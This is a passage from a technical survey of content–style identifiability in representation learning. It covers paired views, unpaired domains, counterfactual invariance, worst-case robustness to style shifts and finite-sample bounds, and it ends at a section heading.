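$$\hat c = \begin{pmatrix} \cos s & -\sin s \\ \sin s & \cos s \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} c_1 \\ c_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat s = s.$$

For every style, $\hat c$ is again a pair of independent standard normal variables. It is independent of $\hat s$ and has the same distribution across any number of domains, however much they differ. Yet if $c_1 > 0$ means "hare", an attacker can flip the sign of $\hat c_1$ by changing the style by $\pi$.

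Shrestha and Fu add a condition on domain variability, which lets them prove that both blocks are identified from as few as two domains. The condition applies to every region of content and style that has positive probability in every domain and that content alone does not define. At least two domains must give each such region different probabilities. This rules out the rotating code, but no finite set of domains with continuous styles can satisfy the condition as stated. In the one-style example, styles between 0.5 and 1.5 have probability 0.24 in both seasons. Lyapunov's 1940 theorem guarantees that a similar region exists for any finite number of continuous distributions. One could limit the condition to regions that a learned code might pick out, but this comes close to assuming that no leaky code passes.

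Shrestha and Fu also do not need to know the sizes of content and style. But when the codes have more outputs than they need, a constant content code can pass both tests while the style code stores everything. They therefore add a penalty on the number of nonzero outputs in the style code. They trained a generator on pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, treating each group as a domain. Changing the content code hardly changed the animal's pose without the penalty, but both pose and breed varied with it. Training evidently tended towards a sensible separation, but the theorem does not explain why.

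In that experiment, pose was content and species was style. A classifier that names the species needs the reverse. Whatever distinguishes the domains becomes style, so the domains should differ only in things the classifier ought to ignore.

### Style that depends on content

Independence often fails as well. *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* (2023) points out that food reviews tend to use words like "tasty", so topic and wording are related. Timilsina and colleagues replace statistical independence with what they call differential independence:

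$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_i} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = 0 \quad \text{for every content variable } c_i \text{ and style variable } s_j.$$

This is the perpendicularity condition that Buchholz and colleagues studied, applied only between content and style. It therefore allows two content variables to affect the pixels in similar ways, and it allows some styles to be more common with some contents.

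The theorem needs this condition only to recover style. For content, it relies on distribution matching and the same condition on domain variability. Without that condition, perpendicular directions do not prevent leakage. Let one pixel show $c$ and another show $s$, with the summer and winter distributions from before. The learned codes

$$\hat c = c + (s-1)^2, \qquad \hat s = (s-1)\,e^{-2c}$$

determine the picture, also satisfy the perpendicularity condition, and have matching content distributions. The content code still leaks.

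The experiments fit this division of labour. When Timilsina and colleagues translated cats into dogs without the penalty that enforces perpendicular directions, the dogs kept the cats' pose reasonably well but often were not the intended breed. That makes the method more useful for editing pictures than for building a classifier that needs only content.

### How labels help distribution matching

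Even a correct content code fails the matching test if the domains contain different proportions of each class. Suppose 90% of the summer pictures show hares, but only 50% of the winter ones do. A classifier built on a code that passes the test predicts "hare" equally often in both seasons, so its error rates in the two seasons must add up to at least 40%.

Matching can also confuse classes that are equally common. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2024) studies this problem in systems that turn sketches into photographs. A system that turns every hare sketch into a teapot photograph and every teapot sketch into a hare photograph still produces the right distribution of photographs. Kong and colleagues warn of a similar confusion between the digits 1 and 9 when each domain shows digits at a different angle.

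*Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* addresses this by matching corresponding subsets of the domains instead of the whole domains. If class labels define the subsets, hares are matched with hares and teapots with teapots. If the two classes have separate codes in one domain, they then have separate codes in every domain. The rotating code could still mix style into the content of hares, but it could not turn a hare into a teapot, so the classifier's prediction would not change within the domains' range of styles. Matching by class requires labels in every domain, but in the usual setting of domain adaptation, which Kong and colleagues study, the new domain has none.

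Their own classifier also uses part of the style. They convert each domain's style to a common scale and let the label depend on the result. A classifier meant to ignore style would therefore have to use only their content block.

### One principle behind the different signals

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that these methods differ mainly in which property of the content stays the same. This is the content's value for paired views and its distribution for unpaired domains. For data over time, it can be the rule by which one moment leads to the next. They show that 30 existing identifiability results are special cases of one framework.

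The framework requires the code to retain enough information about the data and to have the same invariant property as the content. A method can meet the first requirement by reconstructing the input or maximising entropy. These requirements identify content only if the property holds for the true content and fails for any code that depends on something else.

The second half of that condition explains why pairs are so much more informative than domains. The rotating code preserves the distribution of content for every style, so unpaired domains cannot reveal that it leaks style. A single pair can, because the code takes different values on two views with the same content and different styles. Yao and colleagues also stress that the invariance need not come from a causal intervention. A builder can use any known relation between observations that leaky codes would violate.

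### Choosing a signal

| Signal | What to collect | Main assumptions | What the data determine | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and caption | Captioned pictures | The caption fixes all content exactly | A code without style, though it may fold content | A large code includes loosely shared style, such as colour |
| Three or more partial views | Simultaneous recordings from different sensors | Each view determines its own variables, and their number is known | A shared code for each combination of views, with the same risk of folding | Every sensor records the same nuisance |
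| Varied captions | Several captions per picture | Any selection of details can occur with any content | Unions and intersections of what captions mention | People mention only what is unusual |
| Many unpaired domains | At least $2n_s+1$ collections | All hidden variables are independent within each domain | Each style variable, but not content without a further condition | The content code rotates with style |
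| Two or more unpaired domains | Collections that differ only in style | Content and style are independent, and class proportions are equal | Content in simple cases, such as one content and one style variable | Some combination of styles has the same distribution everywhere |
| Unpaired domains with dependent style | The same | Content and style change the pixels in perpendicular directions | Style, if the data already determine content | A curved code still leaks |
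| Domains matched class by class | Collections with class labels in each | Content within a class has the same distribution everywhere, and classes have separate codes | The class, but not all of content | The new domain has no labels |

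## Building the classifier on content and stating what it guarantees

If no style information leaks into the code, a classifier that reads only that code is guaranteed to give the same answer however much the style changes. That answer can still be wrong, and a classifier that uses style is sometimes more accurate even when style shifts.

### The guarantee

Suppose an encoder $g$ block-identifies content, so that $g(f(c,s)) = h(c)$ for an invertible function $h$. Train a second function $w$ that maps codes to labels, and classify each picture $x$ as $w(g(x))$. For any content $c$ and any two styles $s$ and $s'$,

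$$w(g(f(c,s))) = w(h(c)) = w(g(f(c,s'))).$$

A brown hare and a white hare of the same shape have the same code, so they get the same label. The attacker may know $g$ and $w$, look at each picture and its label, and search through every style, but no style changes the answer. If the correct label stays the same as well, the loss under attack equals the ordinary loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{s'} L\big(w(g(f(c,s'))),\,y\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(w(h(c)),\,y)\big].$$

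An ordinary test set therefore measures the error under the worst possible style attack, without anyone having to run the attack.

Because $h$ is also invertible, the best classifier on the code is as accurate as the best classifier on content. This guarantee fails for the folded codes of Cai and colleagues.

The guarantee covers only the styles that the training signal varied, and only over the range in which it varied them. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments, for example, crops and colour distortion gave no protection against changes in the lamp's position. The guarantee also covers only pictures that $f$ can produce, so it excludes most norm-bounded perturbations.

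The guarantee also does not cover changes in how common each content is. A classifier that errs on 5% of hares and 30% of teapots has an error rate of 17.5% if the two are equally common, but 27.5% if teapots make up 90% of the pictures.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the same kind of guarantee without an encoder. Let $Z$ be something that should not influence the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the input we would have seen if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $\phi$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

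$$\phi(X(z)) = \phi(X(z')) \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

If $Z$ is style and changing it leaves content alone, then $X(z) = f(c,z)$, and the content classifier has this property.

Counterfactual invariance can exclude useful information. One of their examples is predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful, where $Z$ is the review's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which really is more helpful. A counterfactually invariant predictor must ignore any such effect of sentiment on length. With paired views, whether length is excluded depends on how we make the pairs. If we only swap "great" for "bad", length stays the same and counts as content. If we ask people to rewrite the review in a different mood, length will probably change and become style.

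Nobody observes both $X(z)$ and $X(z')$ in an ordinary data set, so Veitch and colleagues derive consequences of invariance that they can test on such data. The right test depends on how the data arose. If the label influences the text, as when a reviewer chooses a star rating and then explains it, an invariant prediction must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. If the text influences the label, as when readers vote on a review, and a common cause links $Z$ to the label, the prediction must be independent of $Z$ overall. They add a term to the training loss that penalizes violations of the appropriate condition.

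They tried this on clothing reviews. In half of the reviews, they replaced common words with marked versions, such as "thexxxxx" for "the", so that the marks correlated with the rating. When they trained with the appropriate penalty, switching the marks changed only 1.4% of predicted labels. With the other penalty, the lowest figure they reached was 2.8%, and accuracy fell sharply. In another experiment, they swapped positive and negative adjectives in reviews, and the wrong penalty made the predictions more sensitive to the swap.

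Passing such a test doesn't prove invariance. A classifier built on the rotating code from the previous section would pass the test of overall independence, even though that code leaks style.

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) apply counterfactual invariance to text from several sources. In one example, a system looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. During training, one site deliberately selects notes in which such mentions are common. After deployment it sends ordinary notes, and a system that has learned to recognise the site's writing habits overestimates substance abuse there. Tan, Sheng and colleagues prove that a predictor counterfactually invariant to the source keeps the same average loss when the link between source and label changes, provided that each label's overall frequency stays the same.

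To see why, take the case where the label influences the text, and write the average loss as

$$\sum_y P(y)\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\phi(X), y) \mid Y = y\big].$$

Among examples with the same label, an invariant prediction has the same distribution at both sites, so changing how many of those examples come from each site does not change the expectation. Changing $P(y)$ can change the sum, as in the example with more teapots.

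### What ignoring style can cost

Suppose hares and teapots are equally common. The visible shape agrees with the label in 80% of pictures, and colour agrees with it in 90% of training pictures. The two cues are independent given the label. As shown earlier, the best ordinary classifier predicts the label that colour indicates whenever the cues conflict. Let $q$ be the share of test pictures in which colour agrees with the label.

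| Colour agrees with the label ($q$) | Accuracy when following colour | Accuracy when following shape | Squared error of probabilities based on both cues | Squared error of probabilities based on shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 90% | 80% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 10% (colours reversed) | 10% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Following shape instead of colour lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points if nothing changes and raises it by 70 if the colours reverse. The two policies are equally accurate when colour agrees with the label 80% of the time. Measured by squared error, the probabilities learned from both cues remain better than those learned from shape alone until that agreement falls to about 75%. If the only possibilities are no change and full reversal, following colour has the higher expected accuracy as long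 as the probability of reversal is below 1/8.

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, describe a real case of this trade-off in American credit scoring. A person can be an authorised user of someone else's credit card without being liable for the charges. Scoring models traditionally treated such accounts like the applicant's own, so "credit repair" companies began adding applicants, in name only, to strangers' well-maintained accounts for a fee. This improves the applicant's record but not the chance of repayment. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that adding one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment.

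Excluding these accounts would leave overall accuracy statistically unchanged but would significantly reduce it for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. FICO, which develops credit scores, announced in 2007 that its next model would exclude them. After warnings that exclusion might violate lending rules, FICO gave the accounts less weight instead.

### When content is the best choice

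In the example, when $q$ is 50%, colour gives no information about the label and every classifier errs at least 20% of the time. The classifier that follows shape errs 20% of the time for every $q$, so if $q$ can be 50%, no classifier has a lower worst-case error.

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version for squared error. It assumes that some subset of the input variables, which here would be the content code, has the same relation to the label in every environment. The predictor $\mathbb{E}[y \mid c]$ then has the lowest worst-case error over all distributions that share this relation.

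For any distribution $Q$ that shares the relation, the proof constructs another, $Q'$, with the same contents and labels but with all other variables, including style, drawn independently of both. Under $Q'$ those variables carry no information about the label, so no predictor has a lower error than $\mathbb{E}[y \mid c]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[y \mid c]$ has the same error under $Q$ and $Q'$, every predictor's worst-case error is at least as high as that of $\mathbb{E}[y \mid c]$.

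A predictor that uses only content can also do better on average. In a linear model, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues let the label influence a style variable through a coefficient that varies randomly between environments. If the coefficient is zero on average, the content predictor does at least as well on average in new environments as a regression on all variables. Otherwise, this is guaranteed only if the coefficient varies enough. On a real data set about schools, their method did as well as pooling all the data, but no better. They suspect that the environments did not differ enough. They also stress that training data can't show whether the relation between content and label will hold in a new environment.

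*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) shows that the set of possible shifts can be much smaller. Its model is $y = \phi(x) + \xi$, where hidden causes may link the noise $\xi$ to the input $x$. If at least one possible shift in the input breaks this link, no function has a lower worst-case squared error than the causal function $\phi$.

If no possible shift breaks the link, another function may do better than $\phi$, but its mean squared difference from $\phi$ is at most $4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$. This is because the root-mean-square error of $\phi$ is the standard deviation of $\xi$ under every shift, and a function whose worst-case error is no larger can differ from $\phi$ by at most twice that amount. Choosing such a function relies on an assumption about which shifts can occur, and the function may do worse than $\phi$ if the actual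 shifts fall outside the expected set.

### When weak interventions make style worth using

If colour's agreement with the label can only vary between 85% and 95%, a classifier that follows colour is more accurate than one that follows shape throughout that range. Whether to ignore style therefore depends on how much an attacker or a new environment can change it.

Kühne and colleagues study this as a game. The leader publishes a prediction function. The follower, such as a person applying for credit, then changes some of the input variables for their own benefit. A cautious leader could use only the direct causes of the label. The stable blanket is a larger set that also includes the effects of the label that the follower cannot influence, and the other direct causes of those effects. Kühne and colleagues show that the leader does at least as well with the stable blanket against two common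 kinds of follower, one who wants to maximise the leader's error and one who wants a favourable prediction with reasonable effort.

They prove that no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the best predictor that uses only the stable blanket, if the follower's interventions are strong enough. Roughly, the follower must be able to make the excluded variables useless for predicting the label without changing the distribution of the stable blanket.

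One of their counterexamples shows what can happen otherwise. To illustrate, suppose a camera photographs two equally common kinds of animal in a room where an attacker controls the light. The camera always reads the animal's outline correctly in good light but misreads it with probability $p = 0.1$ in dim light. The attacker may choose the light according to the animal but can't foresee the misreadings.

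The attacker influences both the light and the reading, so the stable blanket is empty, and the predictor built on it assigns every animal a probability of 1/2, for a squared error of 0.25. A better predictor assigns the reading a probability of 1 in good light and 0.9 in dim light. Its squared error is at most $p(1-p) = 0.09$, whatever the attacker does. Requiring the same answer in both lights would rule this predictor out. Dim light can turn either reading into the other, so a predictor whose answer never changes with the light must give every picture the same answer.

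The example works only if the pictures do not fully determine their content. If $f$ is invertible, as the theorems on paired views assume, an encoder could recover the outline in any light.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, found a related problem with methods that predict the label from all the relations that stay stable when an attacker changes other variables. Their predictor has the lowest worst-case error among stable predictors if the label does not directly influence anything downstream of its manipulable effects. When that condition fails, as it does for the camera, a predictor that uses only some of the stable relations can have a lower worst-case error.

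Veitch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about counterfactual invariance. An invariant predictor does not always have the best worst-case performance, because it discards information, such as review length, that may help in every environment. It does have the best worst-case performance if two conditions hold. First, once we know $Z$ and the parts of the input that $Z$ does not influence, everything that $Z$ influences must be irrelevant to the label. Second, every value of $Z$ must occur with at least two labels, which again excludes data sets in which all hares are brown and all teapots are white.

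Kühne and colleagues also tested their theory in simulations. A predictor that used every variable did well against weak interventions, but its error rose sharply as the interventions grew stronger. In an experiment with real measurements from a tunnel with a controllable light source, the follower could choose among up to 49 settings, and the same predictor did worst against large interventions.

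### Grouped examples and unbounded style shifts

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove a guarantee for style shifts of any size without learning a separate content code. Their method, conditional variance regularisation (CoRe), uses groups of pictures that show the same object and have the same label. Several photographs of one person wearing glasses could form a group. The training loss includes a penalty for predictions that vary within a group:

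$$\text{average loss} + \lambda \times \text{average variance of the prediction within groups}.$$

The theorem compares this with a pooled classifier, which trains on the same pictures but ignores the groups. It assumes that style enters the picture linearly, so that $x = k(c) + Ws$ for some function $k$ and matrix $W$, and that the classifier is a logistic regression with weights $\theta$. The classifier's score for a picture is then

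$$\theta^\top x = \theta^\top k(c) + v^\top s, \qquad v = W^\top \theta,$$

where $v$ contains the weights that the classifier effectively gives to the style variables.

With a finite training set, the pooled classifier's $v$ is almost never exactly zero. Any nonzero $v$ lets a large enough change in style push the score arbitrarily far towards the wrong label. If $v = 0.01$ for a single style variable, a shift of 2,000 moves the score by 20, which is enough to turn a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one. The logistic loss has no upper limit, so the worst-case loss over unlimited shifts is infinite.

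Pictures in a group have the same content, so their scores differ only by $v^\top(s - \tilde s)$. An infinitely strong penalty forces these differences to zero. If the groups contain style differences in every direction, $v$ must then be zero. The theorem therefore requires at least as many grouped examples as style variables. As the training set grows, the worst-case loss of the CoRe classifier approaches the lowest worst-case loss that any logistic regression could achieve.

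In one illustration with two-dimensional points, 500 of the 20,000 training examples were grouped. After a style shift, the pooled classifier's error rate was 51% and CoRe's was close to zero.

The infinite loss is partly a result of the idealisation, since real colours have limits and an error rate can't exceed 100%. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also call linearity in style an important assumption, and the theorem does not cover deep networks. Their method's advantage over block identification is that it needs no entropy term to prevent collapse, because the classifier must already keep useful content to predict the labels.

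For small shifts they have a more general result, which also covers nonlinear classifiers. Let $\xi$ be the size of the largest shift, measured relative to how much style normally varies within groups. The worst-case loss is then approximately

$$\text{training loss} + \sqrt{\xi} \times \text{average standard deviation of the loss within groups},$$

so the penalty weight should be about $\sqrt{\xi}$. With a training loss of 0.10, a within-group standard deviation of 0.05 and $\xi = 0.04$, the worst-case loss is about 0.11. If nobody knows how large future shifts will be, they suggest the largest weight that does not considerably raise the loss on validation data.

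### What separation adds to ordinary training

As derived earlier, the best ordinary classifier already ignores style if pictures determine content, labels depend on content alone, and every combination of content and style occurs. Under these conditions, separating content from style makes no difference with unlimited data, but it can help when the training set is limited. The pooled classifier's infinite loss still applies here, because training on a finite sample almost always leaves some weight on style.

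Separating content from style also helps when some combinations of the two are rare. An ordinary classifier has to learn from a few labelled white hares that colour does not matter. Recoloured pairs provide this information for every picture, including unlabelled ones. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen found that grouping augmented copies with their originals, rather than pooling them, reduced the number of copies needed to reach the same test error. An encoder trained on pairs can also be used for other tasks that should ignore the same styles.

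If the data set records style, a simpler remedy is to break its correlation with the label. In the example with 80% and 90% agreement, we can give nine times the weight to pictures whose colour disagrees with the label. Colour then agrees with the label half the time, and the best classifier follows shape. Tan and colleagues built a toolkit with 19 training algorithms and tested robustness to changes in the correlation between source and label. Removing that correlation from the training data remained a strong baseline. This works only for recorded styles and becomes difficult when there are many.

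When content does not fully determine the label, separating content from style changes the decision rule itself, because a classifier that uses only content loses the benefit of using colour but gains protection against distribution shift.

### Adapting to style instead of discarding it

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, propose a way to keep some of that benefit. They split the probability of a label in environment $e$ into a fixed rule and a part that can change:

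$$P_e(y \mid x) = \rho_y\big(x,\, \psi_e(x)\big).$$

The learner estimates the rule $\rho_y$ from labelled training data. It estimates $\psi_e$ anew in each environment from pictures alone, without labels.

Their method can work in the hares and teapots example. Let $x$ be the colour, and suppose that 80% of hares and 20% of teapots look hare-shaped, whatever their colour and environment. Among unlabelled brown pictures in a new environment, let $a$ be the share that look hare-shaped and $p$ the unknown share that are hares. Then

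$$a = 0.8p + 0.2(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{a - 0.2}{0.6}.$$

In the training environment, $a = 0.74$ and $p = 0.9$. If the colours reverse, $a$ falls to 0.26 and $p$ to 0.1. The learner can tell without any new labels that brown now indicates a teapot. Using the reversed colour cue restores accuracy to 90%, compared with 80% for shape alone. In experiments on simulated data and on measurements from a light tunnel, Goddard and Xiang's algorithm consistently outperformed the standard and invariance-based methods they compared it with.

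The calculation requires shape and colour to remain independent given the label. A change of season might preserve this independence, but an attacker who chooses each picture's colour can break it. Suppose shape is misleading in 20% of pictures, and the attacker makes colour agree with the apparent shape in all of them. In the rest, the attacker makes colour agree with shape in 54% of all pictures and disagree in 26%. Colour and shape then agree in 74% of pictures, just as in training, so the calculation still gives colour a reliability of 90%. But colour is right only 54% of the time, while a classifier that ignored it would still be right 80% of the time.

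## How far the guarantee survives imperfect training

The theorem on paired views applies to an encoder that minimises the loss exactly, with unlimited data and a correct model. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the code usually retains some style information. Even an amount that looks negligible on average can give considerable power to an attacker who changes only style.

### A small leak under attack

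Suppose content and style are independent standard normal variables, the label says whether $c$ is positive, and training ends with the code

$$\hat c = c + 0.1s.$$

This code predicts content with $R^2 = 1/1.01 \approx 0.99$, about as well as the codes that von Kügelgen and colleagues trained on synthetic data. On ordinary pictures, its sign gives the wrong label 3.2% of the time. An attacker who sets $s$ to 3 or $-3$, near the edge of what the data contain, moves the code by 0.3 in either direction. The attacker can therefore give it the wrong sign whenever $|c| < 0.3$, which is true of about 24% of pictures.

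| $R^2$ for content | Ordinary error | Error when the attacker picks $s = \pm 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.2% | 24% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.9999 | 0.3% | 2.4% |

The error under attack is roughly proportional to the leak, while the shortfall in $R^2$ is proportional to the square of the leak. Reducing the shortfall a hundredfold therefore reduces the error under attack only about tenfold.

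Even this relation depends on the leak being spread evenly over styles. Suppose instead that the code equals $c$ except in two rare styles, each found in one picture in 20,000, where it equals $c+10$ in one and $c-10$ in the other. The mean squared error is again 0.01, so $R^2$ is still at least 0.99, and the ordinary error is only 0.005%, because these measures weight each style by how often it occurs in the data. But an attacker who can produce both rare styles can make the classifier wrong on practically every picture.

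A low average error still limits the harm from milder shifts. If a new environment makes no combination of content and style more than $K$ times as common as in training, the error rate can rise at most $K$-fold. Smoothness also helps, because a leak that changes gradually and is large at one point must be fairly large nearby, which raises the average. But this helps less as the number of hidden variables grows, because the neighbourhood has one dimension for each variable. With $n$ hidden variables, halving the largest leak that the average allows requires cutting the average squared leak by a factor of $2^{n+2}$, or 4,096 for ten variables, even where no style is rare.

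A worst-case guarantee needs two bounds. If changing the style moves the code by at most $\delta$, and the classifier's score changes by at most $K$ per unit of code, then the score changes by at most $K\delta$. Any picture whose score is further than $K\delta$ from the decision boundary keeps its label when the style changes. The bound on the classifier matters because even a small dependence on style can be amplified. For example, style barely affects the code $(c,\,0.001s)$, but a classifier can recover $s$ completely by multiplying the second component by 1,000.

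### What a low training loss reveals

The alignment loss measures average leakage if each view gets a fresh, independent style, because the mean squared difference between the two codes is then twice the variance of the code at fixed content. With weaker augmentations, the loss can be low even when the code leaks style. For example, if an augmentation typically moves $s$ by only 0.1, the code $c+s$ has a mean squared difference of 0.01.

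Augmentations that slightly alter content cause a further problem. Daunhawer and colleagues note that they make content and style harder to distinguish. Suppose content and hue are both standard normal overall, but within pairs content changes with variance 0.05 and hue with variance 0.02. The best-aligned linear code with one output of fixed variance is then hue. If the augmentation instead changes hue with variance 0.5, the best-aligned code is content. Imperfect pairs can therefore still isolate content if they change style much more than content.

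Methods with a block-identifiability theorem still have to manage leakage in practice. The training loss in *Aligned, yet distinct* includes a weight that controls how much information private to one modality enters the shared code. In a test of matching images to captions, the resulting codes retrieved adversarial captions 2.5 to 3.4 times less often than CLIP with fine-tuned output layers, but they still retrieved some.

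For models trained on labels, a nearly optimal loss guarantees even less about the code. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models, including many classifiers and language models, that score each label by the inner product of an input vector and a label vector. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, their input vectors are equal up to an invertible linear map.

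Nielsen and colleagues prove that this conclusion can fail completely when the two models' probabilities are close but not equal. A confident model gives every wrong label a probability near zero. Rearranging those tiny probabilities hardly affects the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two models' predictions, but it can rearrange the input vectors. In one construction, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the correlation between the two models' vectors never exceeded 0.001.

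Something similar happened in real training. Two image classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their vectors had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, where 1 means they are linearly related. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses.

A stricter distance between predictions, which compares log-probabilities, does limit how much the models' vectors can differ. If two models are within $\epsilon$ of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity between their vectors is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. For the two image classifiers, $M$ was 2 and $\epsilon$ was about 1.55, so the bound was about 6.2. That bound is uninformative because the dissimilarity cannot exceed 1.

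*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), shows that KL divergence also gives a bound if no label's probability falls below some $\tau$. The squared distance between the models' scores is then at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. For $\tau = 0.001$ that factor is about 190,000, so the bound is rarely useful.

Even identical predictions do not determine the code. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes adding outputs to a code without changing its class predictions. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a probe's accuracy at identifying how an image had been transformed rose from 59% to 79%. A new classifier trained on the enlarged code could use that information about the transformation.

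### When the model is slightly wrong

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) point out in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* that some identifiability theorems have no useful approximate version. Suppose a theorem identifies the mixing function within a restricted class, but functions in that class can approximate any continuous invertible function arbitrarily closely, as polynomial and piecewise linear functions can. The class then contains near-copies of the scramblings that the theorem is supposed to exclude, and no realistic amount of data can distinguish a scrambling from a close enough copy.

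To illustrate, they mixed two Gaussian latents with a piecewise linear function that approximates a twist like the one Ghosh and colleagues applied to the square. In theory, this function is identifiable up to a linear map. They started a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode and reconstruct data, at the true solution, but training moved it away to a simple orthogonal transformation of the data.

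The argument also seems to apply to newer results. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) proves identifiability for piecewise affine functions of latents drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, assuming the distribution of the observations is known exactly. Limiting the number of pieces would help, since a function with few pieces cannot approximate an arbitrary twist. The theorem on paired views avoids this objection because it allows every smooth invertible mixing function, but its assumption that the views share content exactly is fragile.

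The guarantee is more robust when the mixing function $f$ nearly preserves distances. Let $\Theta$ measure how far, on average, the derivatives of $f$ and its inverse are from pure rotations. For independent, non-Gaussian latents within a bounded range, Buchholz and Schölkopf choose the explanation of the data that comes closest to preserving distances, and then apply linear ICA. If $\Theta$ is small enough, the average correlation between recovered and true latents is at least $1 - C\Theta^2$ for some constant $C$. They acknowledge that finding this explanation is a hard optimisation problem. The bound also applies only to the average correlation, and a high correlation does not rule out style leaking into the content code. For example, the code $c + 0.1s$ contains style but has a correlation of 0.995 with content.

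Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, bound the error at almost every input instead. They compare two training runs of a network whose final outputs are identifiable. If the layers after the code stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, the two codes agree, up to rotation, reflection and shift, within a constant times

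$$\sqrt{2L + L^2}.$$

The bound is 0.14 for $L = 0.01$ and 0.014 for $L = 0.0001$, so cutting $L$ a hundredfold tightens it only tenfold. However, two runs can agree on the wrong code. To bound the distance from the true latents, Nelson and colleagues also assume independent, non-Gaussian latents, a mixing function that nearly preserves distances, and perfect reconstruction. Such a bound would rule out the two rare styles in the earlier example, because they occur in the data, but it would not cover styles that never occur.

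A model's assumptions about noise can also be wrong. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, give the example of a chest X-ray, where the disease is the latent variable of interest and the depth of the patient's breath counts as noise. Disease may affect breathing, and breathing affects many parts of the image, so those parts remain dependent even when the disease is known. Earlier theorems assumed they would be independent.

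Li and colleagues measure this violation by a number $P$ and prove that the latent block is still recoverable exactly, up to an invertible function, if $P$ is small enough. Otherwise the error is at most

$$\frac{\kappa P + \hat\kappa \hat P}{c_\Theta},$$

where $\kappa$ says how strongly the problem amplifies errors, $c_\Theta$ says how clearly different latent values show up in the observations, and the hats mark the fitted model's values. The threshold for exact recovery depends on gaps between certain probabilities for different latent values. Those gaps shrink to zero when the latents vary continuously, so the exact result appears to suit discrete states better than continuous content. Nobody can compute $\kappa$, $P$ or $c_\Theta$ from the observations alone, since all three involve the hidden variables.

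Good estimates do not always require exact identifiability. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, show that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere when the distribution of the latents is unknown. But the remaining ambiguity is small, and it need not prevent consistent estimation when there are many observed variables.

### How much data the guarantees need

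*Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision* (Lyu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gives a rare finite-sample result for content blocks. The result assumes paired views, content independent of style, and an invertible encoder that solves the training problem exactly. If the network family can represent the ideal code, then with $N$ pairs the average squared derivative of the content code with respect to style is at most of order $N^{-1/3}$.

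In the opening example that derivative is 0.1, and the attacker succeeds 24% of the time. Reducing the derivative to 0.01 would cut the attacker's success to 2.4%. The derivative's square would then be a hundred times smaller, which requires a million times as many pairs according to the bound. Training may do better than the bound. But if the network family cannot represent the ideal code, part of the bound remains no matter how many pairs there are. The theorem also excludes styles near the ends of their range, where an attacker would probably look first. A million times as many pairs would narrow the excluded margin only about threefold.

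Linear mixing is much easier. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, study observations $X = BZ$ from several environments, each of which holds an unknown set of latents constant. For every two latents, some environment must fix the first and leave the second free, and another must do the reverse. About $\log d$ environments can achieve this for $d$ latents. With $n$ samples of $p$ observed variables, and at most $r$ latents free in any perturbed environment, the error in $B$, averaged over its columns, is at most of order

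$$\sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}}.$$

Making the error ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many samples. Because the mixing is linear, any leak of style is linear too, so a small error in $B$ also limits what an attacker can do by changing the style within a bounded range.

None of these results bounds the worst-case leakage of a nonlinear content code learned from pairs.

| Result | Setting | Kind of bound | Does it cover content as a block? |
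|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and Schölkopf | Mixing nearly preserves distances | Average | No, single latents |
| Nelson and colleagues | The same, with perfect reconstruction | Almost every input | No, single latents |
| Nielsen and colleagues (2025) | Two models with similar predictions | Average | No, whole codes up to a linear map |
| Li and colleagues | Noise depends on the latents | Distance from an invertible function of the block | Yes, but without pairs |
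| Lyu and colleagues | Finitely many pairs | Average | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear mixing, several environments | Worst case within a bounded range | No, single latents |

### The distortion that remains

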